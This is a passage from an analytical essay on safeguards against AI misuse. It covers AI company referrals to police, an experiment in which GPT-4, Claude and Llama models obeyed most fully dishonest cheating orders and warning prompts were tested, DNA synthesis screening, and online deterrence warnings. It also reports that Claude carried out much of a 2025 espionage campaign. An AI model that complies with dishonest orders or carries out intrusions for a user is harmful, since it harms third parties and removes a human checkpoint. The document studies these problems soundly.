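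One of the two news stories OpenAI linked as evidence shows how hard it is to interpret even a single referral. Brazilian police arrested a farmer, aged 36, who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, then had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not what ChatGPT replied. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or jailed a man who would never have hurt anyone. The lawyer's complaint seems reasonable either way, because a threat means something different if the chatbot was encouraging a piece of fiction.

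OpenAI makes far more reports about child sexual abuse material than about violent talk. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, up from five a day two years earlier. These decisions are easier because, unlike with violent talk, the user's intent doesn't matter, US law requires companies to report the images, and a central organisation receives the reports.

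Better evidence may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The most useful figures would be the share of referrals in which police found a weapon or a plan, and the number of users who attacked someone after reviewers had dismissed their cases. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing either figure.

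Anthropic's known referrals to the authorities include the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic had evidence that break-ins had already happened, so it did not have to predict what anyone would do. The case is a poor guide to when Anthropic would report a user who has only talked about violence.

### Telling parents and ending conversations

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). The parent and teenager must have linked their accounts. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so such a notice could in principle have reached her family. But a teenager who is planning violence has good reason to register as an adult or to avoid linking accounts.

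OpenAI's distress alerts have failed to reach parents, and may depend on a long history of worrying conversations. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, staff explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13. The institute did not test notices about bans for violence, which should be simpler to send because the company has already decided to ban the user.

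OpenAI is also adding milder responses. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Using these responses on an innocent user by mistake does little harm, so the company can tolerate more mistakes. But pausing an account also hints to a dangerous user that someone may be watching, and it doesn't alert anyone who could help.

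### Lawsuits and possible laws

Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in California in April 2026. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) counts 30 more Tumbler Ridge cases in September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If the province wins that order, a court will help decide where the company sets its threshold.

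OpenAI's main defence is that it had no legal "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision about a patient who killed a woman after telling his therapist that he intended to. The comparison helps OpenAI in one respect, since the company says that the messages named neither the school nor any plaintiff. *Tarasoff* also shows that a warning can fail to prevent violence, because the therapist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go.

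OpenAI has made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the attacker planned. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had read some of the conversations. The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

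Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, so their cases are mainly about the product rather than whom OpenAI should have warned.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and came away disappointed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Fraser singled out how OpenAI assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent, The Logic reports. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

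Lawmakers and judges should write such a duty carefully, because it will change a company's costs. If a company must pay for missed attacks but never for wrongful referrals, it will protect itself by reporting almost everyone who seems alarming. If the duty applies only to what its staff actually know, the cheapest way to avoid it is to employ fewer reviewers and read less. A duty to run a competent review process would avoid the second problem, though courts would then need a standard of competence.

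### The case against wide reporting

The most obvious objection is the number of false alarms. A company that refers everyone with at least a 1 per cent chance of attacking may send the police to as many as 99 harmless people for each real attacker. The harmless people would include novelists, angry teenagers and people whose violent thoughts frighten them. If OpenAI overestimates the chance, the proportion of harmless people will be even higher.

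Some of these visits will be dangerous. Officers who have been warned about a possible mass shooter arrive expecting a gun, and the person who opens the door may be in a mental health crisis. Police have killed people they came to check on. Someone could also type threats while posing as an enemy, hoping the company will get armed officers sent to that person's home.

The third objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Futurism collected angry reactions when OpenAI's policy became widely known in 2025. A public defender worried about what reporting would mean for lawyers who use AI, and a developer thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was passing "interesting" content to the government. Altman had recently said that conversations with ChatGPT should be private in the way that conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor are. A man frightened by his own thoughts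 may need to tell someone about them. If he no longer dares to tell a chatbot, it can't urge him to get help, and the reviewers won't learn about him.

Referrals also bypass a safeguard, the legal process that police normally have to go through to read somebody's private messages. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. It made more referrals than that on its own initiative in the following three months.

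Supporters of referrals can reply that they are rare. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every five million users. Supporters can also point out that people in California still go to therapists, who have had a duty there to protect identifiable victims for half a century. And few people would defend a teacher who read a detailed plan for a shooting and kept quiet to protect the writer's privacy.

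The comparison with therapists is weaker than it looks, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer has only the text and usually can't ask without alerting the user. This is a good reason for companies to require more evidence than a therapist would, but it doesn't justify never reporting anyone. The danger of police visits also depends partly on how the police respond. Officers could bring a mental health worker, and companies could send the whole conversation and explain how uncertain they are.

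The objection that referrals discourage people from confiding is the hardest to answer, because nobody knows how many people they discourage. Most of us would accept 200 referrals that prevented two attacks and discouraged a few hundred people from talking about violent thoughts. But if the referrals discouraged a million people, some of whom would otherwise have got help, the policy could lead to more deaths than it prevents. OpenAI could check whether users mention such thoughts less often after it publicises its referrals, but a fall would be hard to interpret because some users might have moved to a service that has no reviewers.

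## People and businesses whose cooperation a misuser needs

A user who moves to a chatbot that nobody monitors may still need other people. Twenty years ago, the man with forty false invoices might have paid an assistant to write and post them, and the assistant could have refused, warned one of the firms or gone to the police. Bigger crimes needed more helpers, and each helper was a human checkpoint that nobody had designed. AI agents can now do much of the helpers' work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work, so the operators did not have to persuade anyone else to do that part.

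Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much protection is lost when machines replace human helpers, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They suspected that delegating to a machine encourages cheating in two ways. People dislike seeing themselves as cheats, so they may cheat more readily if they can have a machine do it without telling it exactly how. A machine may also follow a dishonest order that a human helper might refuse because carrying it out feels wrong.

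### Asking a machine to cheat

In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and were paid 1 cent for each roll reported as a one, 2 cents for each two, and so on up to 6 cents for each six. Everybody saw the same rolls, for which an honest report earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

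- With explicit rules, they stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- With examples, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six.
- With a broad goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second experiment with 801 people, delegation was optional, and about half of those offered the program used it. Their results were almost the same as those in the first experiment.

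| How people reported | Honest, both experiments | 95% interval, first experiment | 95% interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Broad goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Someone who cheats by turning a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and avoid thinking about them, whereas someone who uses explicit rules has to write down that a die roll of one should be reported as a six. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case in which ride-sharing algorithms, set to maximise profit, urged drivers to move to create artificial price surges.

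The 15 per cent figure needs some caution. Six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating, so a person who set it at random would appear honest only about 14 per cent of the time. The result held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, but that doesn't remove the problem. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to dismiss, because people writing explicit rules could hardly cheat by accident, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected so many of them to cheat.

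These participants were ordinary people tempted by 25 cents, so they resemble careless and tempted users more than determined ones. For such users, limiting the kind of instruction an agent accepts may act as a weak checkpoint. A user who can simply say "get me the biggest refund you can" avoids deciding whether to lie, but has to decide if the agent asks which expenses to claim.

### Human and machine helpers

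People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write one instruction for a human helper and another for a chatbot. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

But human helpers refused far more often than AI models did. Among 975 people, about half of those given a fully dishonest order, meaning one to report a six every time, refused it. GPT-4 nearly always obeyed. In a further test on 55 such orders, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The wording did not explain the gap, since the machines also obeyed orders written for humans, and many humans refused orders written for machines.

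The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task closer to real life. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of the declared amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent. The fully dishonest order in this task was to declare nothing. Machines obeyed it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for the fully dishonest order in the die-roll task. Human helpers obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of fully dishonest orders across the two tasks.

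The gap between human and machine obedience matters more when a crime needs several helpers. Suppose a scheme needs three people who decide independently, and each obeys 25 to 40 per cent of the time, as the human helpers in the experiment did. The chance that all three obey is about 2 to 6 per cent. With three machine helpers that each obey 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 86 per cent.

But the organiser can replace a person who refuses. If he can ask up to three people for each of the three jobs, his chance of filling them all rises to between 19 and 48 per cent. Everyone who turns him down also knows what he is planning, a risk he doesn't run with a chatbot unless somebody reads the conversation.

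### Warnings to the model

Developers can try to make an AI model refuse as a person might. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages in the die-roll task. The first stated generally that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, and the second stated specifically that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third was a prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's request.

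GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat after any of the messages, wherever they appeared. The other three still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, milder messages at the end of the request also worked, except with Llama, and the specific message had no clear effect in the system prompt.

The most effective message, a prohibition of the specific kind of dishonesty, was also the least practical for developers. A fraudster will not add a prohibition to his own request. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to write a separate prohibition for each kind of dishonesty, and nobody can list every kind in advance. A general appeal to integrity would be much easier to use, but it was much less effective.

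All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) studied more recent models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and found that they were more honest when they reasoned before answering. But it tested them on moral dilemmas, not on orders from a user to cheat. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that discusses the Köbis experiments, predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please their users. The 95 per cent figure may not hold for the models of late 2026, which might refuse much more often, or might not if they are better at following instructions.

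### Would real helpers refuse?

Refusing cost the human helpers very little. In the die-roll task, a helper earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the instruction's writer wanted, and only one of the four instructions, chosen at random, counted. Two of the ten rolls were already sixes, so a helper who reported honestly gave up 40 cents if that instruction counted, or 10 cents on average. In the tax task, the average loss was at most 12.5 cents. Outside these experiments, an accounts clerk who refuses the boss may lose a job, and a member of a criminal gang who refuses may face much worse.

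The low stakes also gave participants less reason to refuse. Nobody could go to prison for misreporting a die roll, and only a research team lost money. A clerk asked to send false invoices has stronger reasons to refuse, because the fraud has real victims and the clerk may face prosecution. We can't tell from the experiments which of these pressures is greater, so the refusal rate in a real fraud could be well above or well below the rate in the experiments.

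A bigger problem is that the experimenters assigned helpers at random, whereas criminals choose theirs. Elsewhere in their research, Köbis and colleagues let people pick a helper after seeing how each had reported in the past, and people preferred the dishonest ones, especially when the helpers were machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. An organiser with a reliable accomplice has already got past this checkpoint. Human helpers are therefore a better safeguard against a lone amateur, who doesn't know whom to ask, than against an established gang.

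The orders in the experiment were also plain. When an instruction asked for only some cheating, the helpers behaved much more erratically, perhaps because they couldn't tell what the author wanted. An organiser can exploit the same uncertainty by not explaining the purpose of the work. An assistant who types up invoices from a list may not know they are false. In terms of the formula, the assistant has the power to act (a) but doesn't recognise the harm (d).

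### Carrying out an order and approving one

A person who must carry out an order may be a much better safeguard than a person who only clicks to approve it. Helpers generally have to read an order to follow it, whereas an approver can click "yes" without reading anything. If a helper does nothing, the work doesn't get done. Helpers also do the harm themselves, and the experiments found that people are more reluctant to cheat personally than to have a program do it for them.

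Köbis and colleagues did not include anyone who only approved a report, so they did not test whether people who must carry out a request stop more misuse than people who only approve it. Comparisons with other studies are mixed. Their human helpers failed to carry out 60 to 75 per cent of the fully dishonest orders, far more than the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. But the people who approved each action in Ting Yan's experiment did nearly as well as the helpers, blocking about 60 per cent of the overreach. Like the helpers, they read plain sentences rather than code, so understanding the request may matter more than having to carry it out.

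A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people refuse more often to write a false report than to approve one. Researchers could give two groups the same dishonest instructions and the same pay for complying. One group would type the false report, and the other would approve one that a machine had already filled in. If the typists refused much more often, firms would have a good reason to give a second person part of the job instead of only asking for approval. For example, a firm could require the colleague who checks outgoing files to send the client list personally.

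### How DNA companies check their customers

Businesses can also help a misuser, usually without knowing it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA make it to order from a sequence the customer supplies. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains that nearly all uses are beneficial, including vaccine development and diagnostic tests, but that a malicious customer could use it to create a dangerous pathogen. An AI model that helps with the instructions does not supply the DNA, so the seller is a possible checkpoint even if every safeguard on the model fails.

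Some nucleic acid sellers have checked orders for about 25 years. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces the practice to a few companies that began voluntarily. After the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first, agreed to try a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with databases of sequences from pathogens and toxins that the US government controls.

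The modern check still starts with software, but a match only tells the company to look more closely. Legitimate researchers often need material derived from dangerous pathogens, since they can't develop a vaccine without studying the disease. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards from the UK, the US, an industry group and ISO, the international standards body, and finds broad agreement on the steps:

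1. The supplier verifies the identity of every customer.
2. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which could help someone to build a dangerous biological agent.
3. If it finds one, the supplier checks whether the customer is a legitimate one, for instance a scientist at an institution that does this kind of work.
4. The supplier also checks that this particular order has a legitimate use.

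The buyer may not be the person who ends up with the material. The ISO standard therefore also covers the end user, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis.

An employee who checks a flagged order at a DNA company has advantages over an AI company's reviewer. The DNA company can hold the order until it is satisfied, ask the customer what the material is for and contact the customer's institution. Genuine customers can also usually prove who they are, which isn't true of people who ask a chatbot about door locks.

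The company's motives are less reassuring, because checking customers costs money and sometimes means turning away a sale, and a careless competitor avoids both. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. It names cost as a major reason why few suppliers have adopted full screening, and examines whether AI could do some of the checking. Köbis's helpers gave up about 10 cents to be honest, but a supplier has to pay for checks on order after order and may also lose customers.

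### How consistent the checks are

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have not all screened orders the same way. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the 2024 US framework let them choose commercial, open-source or in-house screening software. *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, reports that many companies screen orders but lack the tools to evaluate how well their systems perform, so a supplier could screen diligently without knowing how much it misses.

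*Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that the accuracy of screening is hard to assess, partly because definitions of risk are ambiguous. It describes how an industry working group tried to build a common test by asking four developers of screening tools to screen the same kinds of sequences. If experts disagree about whether an order is dangerous, they will also disagree about whether a supplier was right to fill it.

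A test of the software also leaves out the human part of the check. A program might flag an order correctly, but a hurried employee might then accept a poor explanation from the customer. In its 2025 recommendations to the US government, EBRC asked for measurable standards for every part of the process, including customer checks and reports to the police, and for trusted outsiders to test the process from end to end. An end-to-end test uses the same idea as planting cases in a reviewer's queue, and only this kind of test would measure d and a together.

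Differences between companies' screening policies are a particular problem for countries that import most of the DNA they use. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* points out that many African regions have no common rule requiring anyone to check that imported material was screened. These regions depend on each foreign supplier's own policy.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds efforts to improve DNA screening, set out their goals for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If suppliers just met both targets, the 90 per cent applied to those that screen, and orders were spread evenly among suppliers, screening would recognise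 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9) of dangerous orders at the first attempt. That would be far better than most of the human checkpoints discussed so far, but it would still miss more than a quarter of dangerous orders.

A refused customer who can quietly try another supplier loses only a few days, so what happens after a refusal matters a great deal. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep would-be attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. They want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, who may then visit the customer.

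They are fairly optimistic but warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates, and that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped.

### What the rules require

The United States has moved furthest from voluntary checks. Its 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new policy.

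Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. This matters because a laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't place an order that a supplier's employee could question.

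NIST will also test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

The policy's main weakness is that it reaches only buyers with federal funding. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. In the formula, the policy mainly improves d and a for scientists who were already quite unlikely to be planning an attack. It improves r for everybody else only if suppliers find it simpler to screen all their customers.

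Several biosecurity experts nevertheless welcomed the policy, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

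Congress could close the funding gap, and members of both parties have introduced bills. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that someone else has to run, but the signers also included leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, which would have to do the screening.

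The UK government has issued guidance to suppliers on how to check their customers. The EU and New Zealand also have initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) discusses alongside the UK's in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to the United States. That would work best if the rules covered the whole American market, not just the federally funded part.

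### When an outside gatekeeper can help

DNA screening is promising because an attacker may need DNA that is hard to make without specialist equipment, relatively few companies sell it, and most honest buyers can show why they want it. These conditions are unusual. Almost anyone can buy a kitchen knife, for example, from almost anywhere, and nobody expects to explain why.

The advantages can also disappear as benchtop machines spread, because more laboratories will be able to make their own DNA and the machine's built-in check will have to replace the supplier's employee. Sentinel Bio is starting to look at other businesses an attacker might need, including automated laboratories and contract laboratories, which do experiments for paying clients. A technician at a contract laboratory may refuse an alarming job, much like the human helpers in Köbis's experiments. An automated laboratory has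 fewer people who could notice such a job.

Much misuse of AI needs no physical material. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague without her consent needs an AI model and a photograph, and he can post the result himself. Propaganda campaigns and many computer intrusions are also carried out entirely through software. An online platform or hosting company may remove the material or close an account, but it often learns of the harm only after it has begun, much as an AI company's reviewer does.

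A fraudster who uses AI to produce fake invoices no longer needs a human assistant, but the target firm's bookkeeper and bank can still stop the payment, and the bookkeeper can call the supplier to ask whether the bill is real. The firm loses the bookkeeper's check if it hands its payments to an AI agent, which may compare bank details more reliably than a tired clerk or may pay every invoice that looks correct.

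## Warnings shown to people seeking something illegal

If no reviewer notices a man making a sexual image of his colleague, he will stop only if he decides to. Some websites, police forces and AI companies therefore show deterrence warnings to people who seem to be looking for something illegal.

### How a warning is meant to work

Deterrence warnings come from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to make crimes riskier, harder or less tempting. It assumes that even people who normally obey the law may offend in the right circumstances. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, the internet can create those circumstances for people curious about child sexual abuse material, because it is quick and cheap and seems anonymous.

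Users stop feeling unobserved when a warning appears a second after their search. They also read that the act is a crime and what the consequences may be, which makes it harder to keep pretending the law is unclear. Many warnings include a confidential helpline as an alternative to continuing. Timing matters most, because a warning reaches people while they are deciding whether to act, unlike a news story about an arrest.

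The user also has to believe the message. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, draw on decades of research into labels for machinery, medicines and poisons, which found that people are more likely to heed a label that is clear, names a specific hazard and comes from a credible source. The paper also cites a study in which adolescents thought a warning that "police may be called" was less effective than adults did, perhaps because the adolescents knew enough about technology to doubt it.

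### Experiments on a decoy website

Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran a working fitness website for men and put up a fake advert there offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Over seven months in 2019 and 2020, 528 people clicked on the advert, most of them probably Australian men aged 18 to 32.

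Software then randomly divided these people into three groups. One group went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site. Another first saw a full-screen warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The third saw the same words with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and the police arrest him. Anyone who then clicked "enter" got a notice that the site was down for maintenance.

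| | No warning | Text warning | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Continued past the warning | – | 98 (55%) | 117 (47%) |
| Clicked "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The warnings stopped roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have tried to get in. The difference between the two warnings' effects was small enough to be due to chance.

About four fifths of the people who continued past a warning went on to click "enter", compared with just under two thirds of those who reached the same page without a warning. We would expect this if warnings mostly turn back people who are wavering.

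The wording of the warnings may not have caused the whole effect. People who saw a warning had to get through two screens, while the others had only one, and websites tend to lose visitors at every extra click. Showing a neutral page to another group would have made it possible to measure how much of the drop came from the interruption alone.

An earlier trial suggests that the wording of a warning matters. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, used an advert for "barely legal" pornography, in which the performers are adults who may look younger. Of the people who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter the site, compared with about 50 per cent of those who read either that the police may track users or that viewing the material may lead to arrest in some countries. These two warnings were more effective than those telling other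 groups that the material might lead them to become aroused by children, or that the performers might suffer long-term distress.

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* describes a similar trial with 474 people, which compared a deterrent message with messages encouraging people to get help. Between 35 and 47 per cent of the people who saw a message tried to enter, compared with about three quarters of those who saw none. Both kinds of message worked, but with fewer than 140 people in each group, the trial was too small to rank them reliably.

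CrimeSolutions rates online warnings "Effective" based on the 2021 and 2022 trials. That seems a little generous, because both trials used the same fitness website and measured whether a person clicked one button. Someone who turned back could have found similar pornography elsewhere that evening without affecting the result.

For legal and ethical reasons, the adverts also offered something short of the crime the researchers wanted to prevent. People who clicked on them may have been easier to deter than someone who searches explicitly for child abuse, or harder, since they had less reason to think they were breaking the law.

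### Warnings on Pornhub

A much larger test involved people who typed such searches. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) studied warnings on the British version of Pornhub, a legal pornography site. From February 2021, users who searched for a banned term saw a warning and a referral to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their sexual interest in children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, says the site's owner has a list of more than 28,000 such terms. The charity also developed a chatbot, which Pornhub added alongside the warning in March 2022. The chatbot gave scripted answers and did not use generative AI.

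Pornhub displayed the warning about 4.4 million times by the end of August 2023. The evaluation measured what share of all searches triggered it:

- In July 2021, with the warning alone, the share was 10.1 in every 10,000.
- In July 2022, with the warning and the chatbot, it was 8.0.
- In July 2023, with the chatbot switched off for most of the month, it was 8.8.

The chatbot may therefore have added something to the warning's effect. But the project also changed the warning's wording in May and June 2023, so the last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot. The data begin after the warning was introduced, so nobody can tell from them how much the warning itself achieved.

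The most encouraging figure is that 82 per cent of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call this the "desist" group. The figure doesn't show how many people the warning stopped, because we don't know how many would have searched for a banned term again without it. Some banned terms were explicit requests for child abuse, but others were ambiguous, and a person who typed one of those by accident had no reason to repeat it.

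The evaluation also counted sessions rather than people. Pornhub recognised a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who came back on a different device or in a private window started a new session. That person could see one warning in each of ten sessions and appear to stop every time. Someone who learned to avoid the banned words would also count as having stopped. So would someone who decided Pornhub didn't have the material and looked for it on another site, which Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure.

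In more than a third of the warned sessions, the user's first action was a banned search. After the warning, these users generally stayed and watched other videos on the site, which is consistent with settling for something legal. A few thousand sessions showed no sign that repeated warnings made any difference.

Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and produced 1,656 requests for information, about one for every 1,700 appearances. The evaluators traced 68 calls and online chats from at least 46 people to the project. Some wanted help to change, others had panicked about going to jail, and a few wanted technical support to make the warning go away.

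The helpline was also closed when use of the chatbot peaked, at 10 pm. It shut at 9 pm or earlier and did not open at weekends. Even so, the project supplied around a fifth of the new visitors to the Stop It Now website's landing page. Showing a message costs very little, so the project was well worth running if it kept a handful of the callers from abusing a child.

The warnings' effect faded, most noticeably after the first three months. People may have become used to the warnings, or those most open to persuasion may have stopped early, leaving a group that was harder to persuade. Scanlan and colleagues suggest changing the message for people who have already seen it. Some participants in *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, a study for an app that blocks abuse material, wanted to change their own block messages to avoid becoming "numb"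 to them.

Most of the offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* said they had never come across a deterrence message. Those who had seen one online closed the page, clicked the back button or ignored it. But a person who stopped for good after one warning would be unlikely to appear in a study of offenders, so we can't use these interviews to estimate how often warnings work. They do suggest that many offenders never reach this checkpoint, which makes r in the formula low.

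### Police adverts against paid attacks

Warnings can also appear before someone reaches an illegal service. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Illegal services called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts, aimed at young people, warned that the attacks were illegal.

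In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined five years of attacks recorded by a network of decoy machines. They used a statistical model to compare weekly attack numbers with the normal trend and seasonal pattern. Attacks on the UK stopped growing during the advertising campaign. Counts of actual attacks are better evidence of reduced harm than clicks on a decoy site.

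Showing that the adverts caused the change is harder. The police could not assign countries or users at random, and other events overlapped with the campaign. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS, a large booter, on 19 December 2017. In April 2018 police closed another booter, Webstresser, and Europol later reported that 250 of its British users were to receive visits or warnings.

The records also gave the victims' locations, not the attackers', so a British teenager who attacked an American would not appear in the British figures. The comparison still makes sense if many customers attack people in their own country, but it doesn't show whether the people who saw an advert gave up, chose a target abroad or took up some other crime.

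Among other police actions, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Sentencing people had no consistent effect. In December 2018, the FBI closed several booters and arrested three operators, which cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. The adverts, by contrast, seem to have prevented further growth. They were also much less drastic and could reach people before they had paid for anything.

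The National Crime Agency describes a later campaign with the FBI and the Dutch police that also showed adverts to people searching for cybercrime services.

### Banners shown to computer intruders

Someone searching for a booter may still be undecided, but researchers have also tested warnings on people who had already broken into a computer. They set up computers for intruders to attack and displayed a banner on some of the machines after the break-in.

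*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports two such experiments. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers. The banner shortened intrusions but didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit what they do to reduce their risk but don't give up altogether. On repeat visits, the banner had less effect when the computer had a fast connection, which may make the computer more valuable to an intruder.

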